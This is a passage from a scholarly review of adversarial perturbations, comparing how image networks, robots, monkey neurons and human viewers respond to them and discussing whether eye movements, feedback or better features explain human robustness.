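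Similar smoothing appears in attacks on networks, even though networks are not linear templates. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, optimised perturbations over images shifted by up to 10 pixels. They showed that this is nearly the same as blurring the gradient of the unshifted image, provided the network responds almost identically when the image shifts slightly. The more they blurred the gradient, the smoother the perturbations became.

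The smoother perturbations also transferred better to networks that the attacker had not examined. Average success against eight defended models rose from about 12% to about 25% for a single-step attack computed on one network, and from about 62% to 82% for the strongest attack, computed on four networks together. Attacks on people also have to transfer, so preparing for movement may help an attacker with that too. However, Dong and colleagues tested only networks, and human vision differs from a network in more ways than networks differ from each other.

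Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, dealt with much larger changes of distance. They attacked a robot that steers its arm using pictures from a camera on its wrist, so every movement changes the view. The robot was supposed to reach for a soup can, and the attack was a pattern on a nearby mustard bottle. The arm started 25 to 80 centimetres from the bottle.

Lee and colleagues optimised the pattern for distant views first, where only coarse features are visible, and added fine detail from closer views later. In simulation, the robot then went to the bottle in 80% of trials, compared with 74% when they used all distances from the start and 67% when they began with the close views. Computing the pattern took about five hours on one graphics card.

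The attack still worked less well in some conditions. In a separate simulated test, its success rate fell from 78% to 34% as the viewing angle grew from under 10° to over 70°. In trials with a real robot, the success rate ranged from 50% to 73% across two patterned objects and two scenes. It was 47% to 57% under various steady lights, but only 33% to 37% when the light kept changing. These results fit the second view, since the changing light made the attack less reliable but did not stop it.

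The robot experiment also shows that an attacker can exploit a viewer's movements. When Lee and colleagues optimised a pattern solely to disrupt the robot's actions, the robot failed to reach the can in 15% of trials, because it recovered once the bottle left its view. When they optimised the pattern to draw the robot towards the bottle, the robot's own movement kept the bottle in view, and the failure rate was 82%.

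### Why tolerance to movement can remove its protection

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that new views protect a viewer. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, studied networks that randomly change each image before classifying it, for example by rotating it or adding noise. A classifier *F* is invariant to a set of transformations if

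*F*(*t*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*)

for every transformation *t* in the set and every image *x*. "Every image" includes the attacker's. If *x*′ fools the classifier, then *F*(*t*(*x*′)) equals *F*(*x*′), and the classifier is still fooled after the transformation. A viewer who gives the same answer from every position gains no protection from changing position.

Yet a useful viewer needs a good deal of invariance, or it would lose track of ordinary objects whenever it moved. Gao and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a task in which each input is a single number. The numbers in one class are spread around −1 and those in the other around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier checks whether the number is above zero. The defence adds a random number with an average of 1 before the check, which at first makes the classifier less accurate. Training moves the cut-off to compensate,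 and a majority vote over many random draws removes the remaining noise.

The table applies their formulas to an attacker who can change each number by 0.5 and a defence whose random number has a standard deviation of 1.

| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Correct answers that survive an attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Random change, no retraining | 71% | 86% | 61% |
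| Random change, retrained | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84% | 82% | 69% |

The third column is the robustness measure Gao and colleagues use. By that measure, the random change helps until the classifier learns to ignore it. The last column shows no real gain in this example, because the defended classifier makes so many extra mistakes on ordinary inputs that it gets fewer answers right under attack than the undefended one.

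They found the same conflict in image classifiers. When they trained a network on images altered by up to six random transformations, its accuracy rose above 90%, but the success rate of attacks also rose to nearly 100%. Other randomised defences have failed too, including one that Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) broke in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*.

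The extra computation can be small. When Gao and colleagues rotated each image at random by up to 90° either way, an attack with 50 gradient computations per image fooled the network every time, whether or not it averaged over several rotations at each step. An ordinary attack gets a new rotation at every step, so it averages over rotations as it runs. Stronger randomness did require more computation. Against heavy added noise, a targeted attack with 1,000 gradient computations succeeded on 40% of images when it averaged over ten samples per step, and on 35% when it did not average.

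The argument has three exceptions, all of which could apply to people. The first is an attacker with limited knowledge. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary of the work, reports that randomness hinders an attacker who can only try a small number of inputs and observe the answers, but that the researchers found no evidence that it works against one who knows the whole system. An attacker who targets people can seldom test thousands of patterns on them and has to rely on transfer. Lee and colleagues found that their pattern drew the robot to the bottle in 79% of trials with the network they had attacked and in 57% to 71% with networks they had not, but all of these were image networks of a similar kind.

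The second exception is a viewer who is invariant to movement for real objects but not for perturbations. Luo and colleagues claimed this for networks that crop an image. The invariance argument does not refute their claim, because it applies only to viewers who are invariant for every input. But the claim holds only if the viewer's tolerance to movement does not extend to the attacker's pattern, and an attacker can use expectation over transformation to search for patterns that keep their effect when the view changes.

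The third is a task that divides into separate tests, each of which the attacker has to beat. Depth perception is a good candidate. An attacker can optimise the shading of a painted step over thousands of viewpoints, but no paint on a flat floor can produce the binocular disparity of a real step. More computation doesn't help, because the obstacle is the attacker's lack of control over disparity, not the transformations.

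### How far the argument applies to human eyes

Under the invariance argument, eye movements would offer no protection if people recognised an object equally well wherever its image fell on the retina. In *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, Han, Roig and colleagues (2020) measured how close people come to this. They showed pairs of Korean letters to people who did not know Korean, flashing each letter for 33 milliseconds, and asked whether the two letters were the same.

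Changes of size made little difference. Accuracy stayed above 83% (chance was 50%) even when one letter was ten times as large as the other. Changes of position mattered more, especially for small letters. People who had seen a 2° tall letter at the centre of gaze could still match it 7° away, but with letters half a degree tall, accuracy dropped significantly after a shift of only 1°. Poor acuity does not fully explain the drop, because three native Korean speakers scored above 85% with the same small letters 3° from the centre.

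The invariance argument therefore applies to some patterns more than others. A saccade of 6° may well change how a person responds to a small, unfamiliar pattern, but it probably makes less difference to a large or familiar one. This is consistent with the calculation with stripes. It also suggests that walking closer protects people less than one might think, unless it reveals detail they could not see before.

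Even large images can look different in different places. Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Taylor and colleagues (2018), in *Idiosyncratic, Retinotopic Bias in Face Identification Modulated by Familiarity*, blended photographs of people whom the participants knew and flashed the blends 7° from the centre of gaze. Where a blend appeared partly determined which person the participants saw in it. These biases differed between participants, were stable over at least four weeks, and were smaller for people the participants knew better. If an attack relied on an ambiguous face, a viewer could therefore identify it differently from one glance to the next. But these blends were deliberately ambiguous and shown in peripheral vision, and people can usually look straight at a face.

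Eye movements also differ from randomised defences because people choose where to look. In *Active sensing in the categorization of visual patterns*, Yang, Lengyel and Wolpert (2016) hid a pattern behind a mask and revealed a small patch wherever the participant looked. The three participants had to decide whether the pattern was patchy or striped. They looked in different places for different patterns, and they did considerably better than when a computer revealed patches at random. Yang and colleagues estimate that participants selected the next location with about 70% efficiency, after allowing for noise and inaccurate eye movements.

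Choosing where to look can help viewers who suspect something, because they can examine an edge, compare two parts of a surface or find an angle that the attacker did not design for. Unsuspecting viewers have less reason to do this. They look for whatever best distinguishes the possibilities they are considering, and deception may not be one of them.

Chosen fixations are also easier to predict than random ones. In *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2025) recorded the eye movements of 200 people looking at photographs, some with a task and some without. Those without a task looked most often at people and at the objects that mattered most to the scene's meaning, which the researchers identified by deleting objects one at a time and checking how much people's descriptions changed. Small alterations that changed the meaning of a scene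 also changed where people looked. An attacker could therefore guess where many fixations will fall, and perhaps influence them.

In expectation over transformation, this means giving likely fixations more weight in *T*. The perturbation can generally be smaller if it only has to work across a narrower set of views. If the pattern changes where people look, the attacker has to update that set as the pattern develops. Lee and colleagues did this by letting the simulated robot act on each new version of the texture. They could do so because they had the network that controlled the robot, whereas models of human gaze are far less complete.

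Scatter in eye movements also limits how well an attacker can predict where the viewer's gaze will land. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, saccades landed around their targets with a standard deviation of at least about 0.4°. That is more than 8 pixels on the screen Elsayed and colleagues used, where a pixel covers about 2.8 arcminutes. If the scatter follows a bell curve and the viewer's template is fixed on the retina, the scatter removes essentially all of the average effect of stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. Stripes that repeat every 40 pixels would need about 2.4 times the amplitude to keep the same average effect. A viewer who tolerates shifts would be easier to attack, because the template would in effect move with the image.

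### Several glances at one object

People seldom have to decide from a single glance, but pooling several glances does not necessarily protect them. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that a classifier that averages its answers over random transformations is itself a fixed function of the image, so an attacker can target the averaged answer directly.

Suppose a viewer takes five glances and goes with the majority, and each glance independently has a probability *p* of giving the attacker's chosen answer. The attack wins at least three of the five with probability

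10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

An attack that works on 40% of glances wins the vote only about 32% of the time, while one that works on 82% of glances, like the turtle, wins about 96% of the time. As with a car that votes over video frames, an attack has to succeed on more than half of the glances to beat this viewer.

A cautious viewer could instead become suspicious if any glance disagrees with the others. With five independent glances, the turtle would look like a rifle every time in only 37% of cases. With 20 glances, that falls to about 2%. This rule makes an attack much harder than voting does, although a viewer who sees a rifle four times and a revolver once may not find that suspicious.

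Both calculations assume that the glances are independent, but real glances at one object are not. The most basic reason is that they share almost all their viewing conditions. Athalye and colleagues took their 100 photographs from all around the turtle. A seated person sees it from one side, at one distance and in one light, and moving the eyes changes none of these. The 82% figure may mean that the attack works nearly every time from most positions and hardly ever from the rest. If so, a seated viewer's second glance mostly repeats the result of the first.

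Fixations also tend to return to similar places. *Exploring the role of gaze behavior and object detection in scene understanding* reports that they cluster near the centres of some objects, such as buses and televisions, and on the faces of people and animals.

The brain adds a further dependence between successive judgements. Corbett, Fischer and Whitney (2011), in *Facilitating Stable Representations*, asked people to estimate the number of dots in brief displays and measured how much averaging two estimates of the same number improved accuracy. Averaging helped less when the two displays were closer together in time, and when they appeared on the same side of the visual field. In *Serial dependence in a simulated clinical visual search task*, people's mistakes leaned towards the previous object by up to 7%. The effect lasted up to 12 seconds, or 36 fixations at three per second, and occurred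 only between similar objects that appeared near each other. Neither experiment tested repeated glances at one continuously visible object, so the size of the effect there may differ.

The table shows how dependence between glances affects the two rules. In the last two columns, all five glances give the same result in half of the encounters and are independent in the other half. The one-half share is only illustrative, because nobody has measured it for adversarial objects.

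| Success per glance | Wins a vote, independent glances | All five agree, independent glances | Wins a vote, partly repeated glances | All five agree, partly repeated glances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 1% | 36% | 21% |
| 59% (baseball) | 67% | 7% | 63% | 33% |
| 82% (turtle) | 96% | 37% | 89% | 60% |

Dependence between glances weakens the effect of voting in both directions, so it slightly helps a poor attack and slightly hurts a good one. It matters much more to a viewer who watches for disagreement, because the glances that should have exposed the attack now often give the same wrong answer. To get more independent evidence, a viewer has to change what the glances share. Walking to the other side of the object or taking it into a different light should help more than looking at it ten more times from the same chair.

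## The view that human robustness comes from elsewhere: experiments with brief and unlimited viewing

The first two views both treat a viewer's movements as an obstacle to an attacker. The third view is that people would resist most perturbations even in a single glance, with their eyes still. If they do, and if better-chosen perturbations deceive them however long they look, eye movements cannot be their main protection.

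There are three main candidates for what protects them instead:

- Recurrent processing: most image-recognition networks pass information forward once, from the picture to the answer. In the brain, later areas also send signals back to earlier ones, which could correct a mistaken first impression.
- Better features: people may recognise objects by properties that a small perturbation barely changes, such as overall shape.
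- Lack of access: without the gradient of a brain, attackers may be missing weaknesses that people do have.

Recurrent processing and better features would make human vision itself robust, whereas attackers' lack of access to the visual system would protect people only until someone built a good enough model of it.

### Pictures that vanish before the eyes can move

Showing a picture for less time than a fixation lasts prevents viewers from moving their eyes around it. Elsayed and colleagues did this with 38 people. Each participant looked at a cross in the middle of a screen until a picture replaced it for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, followed for 20 milliseconds each to interrupt the brain's processing of the picture. The participant then chose one label from a pair: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

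Viewers have no time to make a saccade in 63 milliseconds. Their eyes still drift, but at 0.5° to 1° per second this shifts the image by only 2 to 4 arcminutes, or roughly one pixel of these pictures. In the earlier calculation, shifts over a range of one pixel removed only about 10% of the effect of stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. The experiment therefore comes close to measuring how well people resist a perturbation without any movement.

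The researchers computed each perturbation on ten networks together, with a budget of 32/255, and aimed it at the wrong label of the pair. A change of that size might cause mistakes simply by spoiling the picture, so they also made control pictures by flipping the perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks outside the ten, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

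*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people's error rate was only 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial pictures than with the flipped ones. The paper's first experiment is the one from 2018, with the same 38 people, so it is not a replication.

In another condition, neither label was correct. A participant might see an airplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog", and have to choose between cat and dog. For this condition they raised the perturbation budget to 40/255. People chose the target label more often than chance in all three groups of pictures. Reduced image quality can't explain this, because it wouldn't make people prefer one wrong label to the other.

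This preference was significant among people's faster answers but not among their slower ones. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered faster when they were more confident, and that they were more confident when the perturbation had worked. The slower answers may therefore come from pictures on which it had failed, so the difference may not mean that a little more thought corrects the mistake. If more thought did correct it, eye movements would not be responsible for the correction, because the picture had already gone.

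The small increase in errors supports the third view. The perturbations fooled two unfamiliar networks most of the time but added only a few percentage points to people's errors, even though the people could not move their eyes. The result does not show what protected them. The attacker's lack of access to their brains may have done so, since the two test networks resembled the ten attacked ones far more than a brain does.

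### Unlimited viewing

Elsayed and colleagues believed that people with unlimited time would not make these mistakes, and inferred that feedback in the brain protects them. Alternatively, they suggested, people with unlimited time may be highly vulnerable, but to perturbations that an attacker can't find by studying networks without feedback. Their evidence about long viewing was thin, consisting of their own inspection of the pictures and an email survey of 13 participants about a picture of a spider that people had often mistaken for a snake.

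Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The participants mislabelled 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the flipped ones. This difference of 4.6 percentage points is within the range of 4 to 9 points for brief viewing. The comparison is rough, because the brief test also included other animals and vegetables and took place in a laboratory, while the untimed one was online. But it gives little sign that unlimited viewing time and eye movements protected people from the effect.

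Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation may partly work by covering details that distinguish a cat from a dog, which the flipped version would usually leave visible. People would then lack evidence rather than be misled by false evidence, so this may not be deception in the full sense. Further glances could not recover the covered details.

Three further experiments used small perturbations, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they wanted, and chose the one that looked more like a named object. In one experiment, they might see two versions of a picture of an omelette and have to say which looked more like a cat.

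| Experiment | The two versions | People | Choices that followed the perturbation, in percentage points above chance | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 | The perturbation might only sharpen or blur the cat |
| 3 | A picture perturbed towards "cat" and the same picture with that perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 | The unflipped version looked more distorted, though a control test suggested people did not judge by this |
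| 4 | A picture perturbed towards "cat" and the same picture perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 | The question makes little sense to the participant |

In Experiment 4, people shown the same pair of pictures chose differently depending on which object the question named, so they were not just choosing the version that looked cleaner or more striking.

The effect is reliable but very small. At a budget of 2, people in Experiment 4 followed the perturbation on 52% of trials, while a network that played no part in computing it did so on 85.3%. If people chose at random whenever the perturbation had no influence, it decided their answer on only 4% of trials. The same calculation gives about 71% for the network. The task also made it easier for the perturbation to influence people, because both versions showed the same object and nothing else could guide the choice. When people had to name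 the object in a single picture, they made relatively few mistakes even at a budget of 16.

People could look back and forth between the two versions, so the bias survived ordinary eye movements, though we can't tell from these percentages whether it would have been larger without them. Because the participants used their own screens at various distances, the researchers also designed the perturbations to withstand changes of view. They computed them by expectation over transformation, with rotations of up to 30°, reductions to as little as half size and shifts of up to a quarter of the picture's width. The result therefore fits both the view that movement only makes an attack harder and the view that human robustness comes from elsewhere.

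Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that the layer they used to imitate the eye's blurred periphery was important for attacks on people, but Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliable improvement from adding it. If the eye's uneven resolution were a major obstacle, a perturbation that allowed for it should have worked noticeably better.

### Perturbations from robustified networks

These experiments used networks that small perturbations fool easily. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used robustified networks instead. Researchers robustify a network by attacking it repeatedly during training and teaching it to give the right label anyway. The network then has to rely on features that a small perturbation can't easily change. An attack has to change those features, which may also be the ones people use.

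The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and chose one of nine animal categories. The L2 budget was 30 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to changing every value by about 8% of its range. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart on the same scale.

| Source of the perturbation, at a budget of 30 | Effect on people |
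|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Almost none |
| Blending in a photograph from the target category | No measurable steering towards the target |
| Robustified network, aiming for any wrong answer | About 90% of answers no longer named the original animal |
| Robustified network, aiming for a chosen animal | 60% of answers named the chosen animal (chance was 11%) |

This is the clearest evidence for the third view. The ordinary and robustified networks had the same architecture and differed only in training, and their perturbations were tested with the same people, kind of picture, perturbation budget and viewing time. A view of 200 milliseconds usually leaves no time for a saccade, so eye movements can't explain why the ordinary network's perturbations failed. Those perturbations failed because they changed things that hardly matter to human vision.

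People were still more robust than a second robustified network, needing a perturbation about twice as large to show the same level of disruption. But this gap is much smaller than the one between people and ordinary networks. The attack also takes little computation. The researchers could compute 100 perturbed pictures in under five minutes on one graphics card.

In follow-up experiments, the disruption changed little as the viewing time varied from 100 to 800 milliseconds. People can make about two or three saccades in 800 milliseconds. If each one scrambled the perturbation, they should have recognized at least some of the original animals. The pictures were about 6° wide and 224 pixels across, so even a 2° saccade would have moved them by about 75 pixels on the retina.

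However, this is a limited test of how much looking around can help. The picture was so small that its edge was only 3° from its centre, and people can still resolve detail about two pixels wide at that distance. They therefore saw nearly everything in the first glance and could gain little from later ones. Also, 800 milliseconds is still a limited viewing time.

A more serious objection is that people may not have been wrong at all. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) had already warned about large budgets in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They cite work showing that an attacker with an L2 budget above 20 can change people's answers just by pasting a picture of the target object into the image. A budget of 30 is enough to change every colour value by 30% of its range in a patch 58 pixels square, a quarter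 of the picture's width. The objection also applies to the 2018 experiment, whose budget Guo and colleagues convert to an L2 size of 48.7.

The perturbation budget is so large that people may be naming what the picture now shows, in which case looking for longer shouldn't change their answer. The failure of blending shows that not every change of this size works, but blending spreads the change thinly over the whole picture, so its failure doesn't settle whether people are naming what they see. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that perturbations well below the size of the difference between two photographs can control what people report, but weaker evidence that people who look around remain deceived about what is really there.

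### Sensitive neurons and robust perception

Guo and colleagues used much smaller perturbations and measured their effect in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area at the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. They recorded from 21 sites, each of which picked up the activity of several neurons. The monkey held its gaze on one point while each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds.

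They defined the sensitivity of a site as the largest change in its response that a perturbation of a given size could cause, averaged over many pictures:

*s*(*ε*) = E[max |*r*(*x*) − *r*(*x* + *δ*)|], with ‖*δ*‖ no larger than *ε*

Here *r*(*x*) is the response to picture *x* and *δ* is the perturbation. They divided this by how much the site's response normally varied across pictures, which let them compare neurons with network units.

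Since they could not compute the gradient of a neuron, they fitted a network to the recordings and attacked that:

1. Compute perturbations that should raise or lower each site's response, according to the model.
2. Show the monkey the original and perturbed pictures and record its responses.
3. Retrain the model on the recordings.
4. Repeat the next day with new pictures, for six days in all.

The sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than those of robustified networks. The neurons' real sensitivity must be at least this high, because the attack on them relied on an imperfect model, while the attacks on the networks used exact gradients.

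Quite modest perturbations, with an average L2 size of about 4, could make a picture from a category that a site normally responded to weakly excite it as much as its preferred category did. At a size of 10, the response reached about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category. The perturbed pictures usually did not look like members of that category.

In a separate test, 50 people saw an original and a perturbed picture one after the other, for 100 milliseconds each, and said whether they were identical. They were right 51% of the time for perturbations of size 1, where guessing would give 50%. The monkey's neurons responded to perturbations of that size.

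The monkey held its gaze steady, so the tenfold difference in robustness between its neurons and an ordinary network was present in a single short view. But the neurons were no more robust than the units of a robustified network, so something else would have to explain any greater robustness in perception. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct errors when it combines many neurons or in a later area, or that perception may be less robust than people think. Comparing several glances could be one such correction, but their experiment can't test this because the monkey had only one glance at a time.

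### Feedback, features or lack of access

The evidence that recurrent processing makes people robust is weaker than the 2018 experiment suggested. If feedback protected viewers, the perturbation should have had less effect when they had unlimited time, but the later untimed test shows little sign of that. Gaziv and colleagues' robustified networks had no feedback connections and still came within a factor of two of human robustness. Feedback therefore isn't necessary for most of the resistance, though it could still account for some of people's remaining advantage.

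Another test looked at ordinary mistakes. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, asked whether people and networks find the same pictures difficult. They flashed pictures for between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and gave people 800 milliseconds to answer. They measured agreement by

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

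where *p*ₒ is the share of pictures that both got right or both got wrong, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two observers are each right 80% of the time, they should match on 68% of pictures by chance alone. If they actually match on 80%, *κ* is 0.375.

Klein and colleagues found that people's mistakes resembled a network's more closely as viewing time increased, and that agreement never exceeded the level known from earlier work with longer exposures. They conclude that people and networks differ from an early stage, because agreement should have been highest at short exposures if people started out processing a picture like a network and feedback then changed the result. But they used noisy and blurred pictures, not adversarial ones, and could not rule out up to 200 milliseconds of recurrent processing.

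Evidence from networks with feedback is mixed. Veerabadran and colleagues cite several studies in which recurrent connections made networks more robust to attack. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) tested networks and people on partly hidden, cluttered and scrambled pictures, and found no simple relationship between recurrence, model size and performance.

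The explanation based on better features has stronger support, because changing only a network's training was enough to make its perturbations work on people. The type of network also matters. In a fifth experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which process a picture through small neighbourhoods, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of it directly. The self-attention networks relied somewhat more on shape. When asked which picture looked more like the target, people chose the one perturbed using a self-attention network 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. They also tended to prefer perturbations with stronger edges.

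However, robustified training does not reproduce human vision. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) paired robustified networks and used an image generator to find pictures that the two networks confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "garbage truck". They made 1,008 such pictures, and 60 people chose between the two labels without a time limit.

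Each of the four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance, on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. A network can therefore resist small perturbations and still have category boundaries quite different from people's. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that human robustness arises through anything like adversarial training.

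The same experiment shows why lack of access may matter. The four networks agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time when they judged pictures that the researchers had made using only the other networks. Another 17 robustified networks averaged 67.3%, compared with 81.3% agreement between two people. A network's worst disagreements with people appeared only when the search targeted that network. Nobody has been able to search for a person's weaknesses in this way, and Reznik and colleagues point out that individual people could have hidden weaknesses of their own.

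The work on monkey neurons gives an idea of how much an attacker could gain from better access. Between the second and sixth days, as the model learned from more recordings, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7 times. An attacker who could repeatedly test people and refine a model of their responses might make similar progress. Better features and attackers' lack of access together probably explain more of people's resistance to ordinary perturbations than feedback does, but no experiment has measured how much each contributes.

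### What the experiments leave out

A defender of active sensing can accept most of these results and still doubt the conclusion. The argument for active sensing concerns perturbations that an attacker has tuned to one view. An ordinary network's perturbations are not tuned to a human viewer, so their failure in a single glance does not show how movement would affect perturbations that are. Those from robustified networks are closer to being tuned to a human viewer, but at a budget of 30 they may consist largely of coarse, visible features, which movement should disturb least according to the calculation with stripes.

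All the experiments also used flat pictures on screens, where depth cues can't help anyone tell a cat from a dog. None of them deliberately changed the light or let people walk around an object. Veerabadran and colleagues prepared their perturbations for different screens and seating positions, but that differs from giving one person several views of a solid object. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a painted step or a false hole in the floor would fool people.

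It is also hard to study eye movements by varying viewing time, because a longer look gives people both more glances and more time to process each one. If people make fewer mistakes after two seconds than after 63 milliseconds, either could be the reason. The inference from the 2018 experiment to feedback had this flaw, and it also rested on thin evidence about long viewing. Even if people with more time did resist the perturbations, their eye movements might have been responsible rather than feedback.

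The problem is less serious when a longer look makes no difference, since that suggests neither extra glances nor extra processing helped. This is why the results for 100 to 800 milliseconds are informative. They may even mainly test the effect of extra glances. The main experiment had no mask to interrupt processing and no deadline for the answer, and if the follow-ups were the same, the brain could keep processing a picture after it disappeared.

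### Separating extra glances from extra processing

An experiment could separate the two by giving people a long look without letting the image move on the retina. A gaze-contingent display can do this by moving the picture with the eye, so that the same part of the picture always falls on the same part of the retina. Vision scientists call this retinal stabilisation. The attack experiment would need at least three conditions:

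| Condition | Display | Different views on the retina | Time for processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 100 milliseconds, then a mask | One | Short |
| Held still | 2 seconds, with the picture moving with the eye | Effectively one | Long |
| Free | 2 seconds, with the picture fixed on the screen | About five to nine | Long |

In each condition, the measure would be the number of extra errors that the perturbation causes:

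*D* = errors with the adversarial picture − errors with the flipped control

If processing time protects people, *D* should be much lower in the held-still condition than in the brief one, and free viewing should lower it little further. If eye movements protect them, *D* should stay high when the picture is held still and fall only with free viewing. If neither helps, *D* should be about the same in all three conditions.

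Intoy and Rucci (2020), in *Finely tuned eye movements enhance visual acuity*, have already used this technique with an eye chart. Seven participants identified the orientation of small letters in trials lasting about 12 seconds. When the system held the letters nearly still on the retina, with about 1 arcminute of movement remaining, correct answers fell by about 25%. The letters had to be about 40% larger to restore the original performance.

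That loss of acuity complicates an attack experiment. Holding the picture still would make fine perturbations harder to see, so people might seem to resist them only because they couldn't see them well. The flipped control does not fully solve this, because the loss could weaken the adversarial perturbation's influence while leaving the animal easy to recognise. It would be safer to use fairly coarse perturbations and to check separately that people can see them equally well in both long conditions.

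Another difficulty is that a stabilised image gradually disappears after a few seconds, according to *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in*. Intoy and Rucci did not have this problem with sharp, high-contrast letters at the centre of gaze, and they note that fading typically affects faint, coarse patterns seen far from the centre. A large photograph contains many such patterns, so fading is less likely to interfere with a two-second view than with a twelve-second one.

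Holding the picture still also prevents people from choosing what to look at. A fourth condition could separate the effect of this choice from the effect of movement. The participant would keep looking at one point while the picture jumped around, reproducing the shifts caused by another person's eye movements during free viewing. If this protected people as well as free viewing did, the changing image would explain the protection. The choice of where to look would matter too if free viewing worked better.

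The experiment would need many trials because the effects are small. Suppose that when the picture is held still, the perturbation raises errors from 8.9% to 13.5%, the same rates as in the untimed cat-and-dog test, and that it has no effect with free viewing. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 1,300 answers for each kind of picture in each of the two conditions, or roughly 5,300 in all. Twenty people could provide them in fewer than 300 trials each, if differences between people did not add much noise.

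## How large physical attacks must be, and whether people would notice

An attack that alters a real object usually needs a larger change than one that alters a picture on a screen, because the change must still work after it is printed and seen from different distances and angles and in different light. Size matters because the conclusion of the argument for active sensing is that a perturbation can still work during movement only if it is large enough for people to notice.

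### Flat pictures and solid objects

Athalye and colleagues also measured how far the colours of each altered picture were from the original, averaged over its pixels. The average distance was 0.000056 for flat images and 0.0059 for rendered solid objects, about 100 times as much.

This does not mean that a physical attack needs a change 100 times as large as a digital one, because both sets of pictures existed only inside a computer and both had to survive transformation. The solid objects had to work from every direction, while the flat images had to work only over a limited range of rotations, and the items were different. For the flat images, the researchers put a fixed weight on keeping the change small, but for each solid object they tried four weights and chose one by its success rate. The plain background around each solid object also lowers the average change across the picture,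 so the change on the object itself was larger than the reported average.

Athalye and colleagues describe many of their altered images as impossible to tell apart from the originals and others as noticeably changed. They expect that more accurate colour printing would have let them make smaller changes to the printed objects.

### The same picture on a screen and on paper

A fairer comparison is to keep the size of the change the same and measure how much of the attack survives. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, held roughly straight in front of the page in normal indoor light. A program used markers in the corners of each page to straighten and crop the pictures. Each test used 102 randomly chosen pictures.

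They used the fast and basic iterative methods, which Lu and colleagues later tried on stop signs. They also used a least-likely method, which takes small steps like the basic iterative method but aims for the label to which the network gives the lowest probability.

| Method and budget | Correct, altered file | Correct, photo of altered print | Correct, photo of unaltered print | Attacks undone by printing and photographing |
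|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 16/255 | 36% | 36% | 80% | 13% |
| Fast, 2/255 | 35% | 55% | 66% | 61% |
| Basic iterative, 16/255 | 28% | 49% | 73% | 40% |
| Least-likely, 16/255 | 1% | 60% | 71% | 72% |

The least-likely method was almost perfect when the network received the file directly, but it had little effect once the images were printed and photographed. The crude fast method remained almost as effective after printing when larger pixel changes were allowed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtle combinations of pixel values, which a printer and a camera easily disturb. Consistent with this, the iterative attacks did even worse after printing when the researchers used only pictures that the network had mislabelled with high confidence.

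They also simulated each kind of disturbance separately. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks, whereas blur, noise and image compression undid up to 80–90% of the iterative ones.

Kurakin and colleagues did nothing to prepare their perturbations for the printer or the camera. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, included both in the computation:

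1. Print the altered picture, photograph it and crop the photograph.
2. Give the photograph to the network and measure how wrong its answer is.
3. Compute the gradient for the photograph and apply it to the original file, as if brightening a pixel in the file would brighten the same pixel in the photograph by the same amount.
4. Change each pixel by one grey level (out of 255) in the direction that helps, and print again.

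In effect, they treat the photograph as

*x* + *δ* + *C*

where *x* is the original picture, *δ* is the perturbation and *C* is everything the printer and camera add. They measure *C* afresh in each round and treat it as a constant when computing the gradient. This is inaccurate about the size of each effect but usually right about its direction, which is all that this kind of attack uses.

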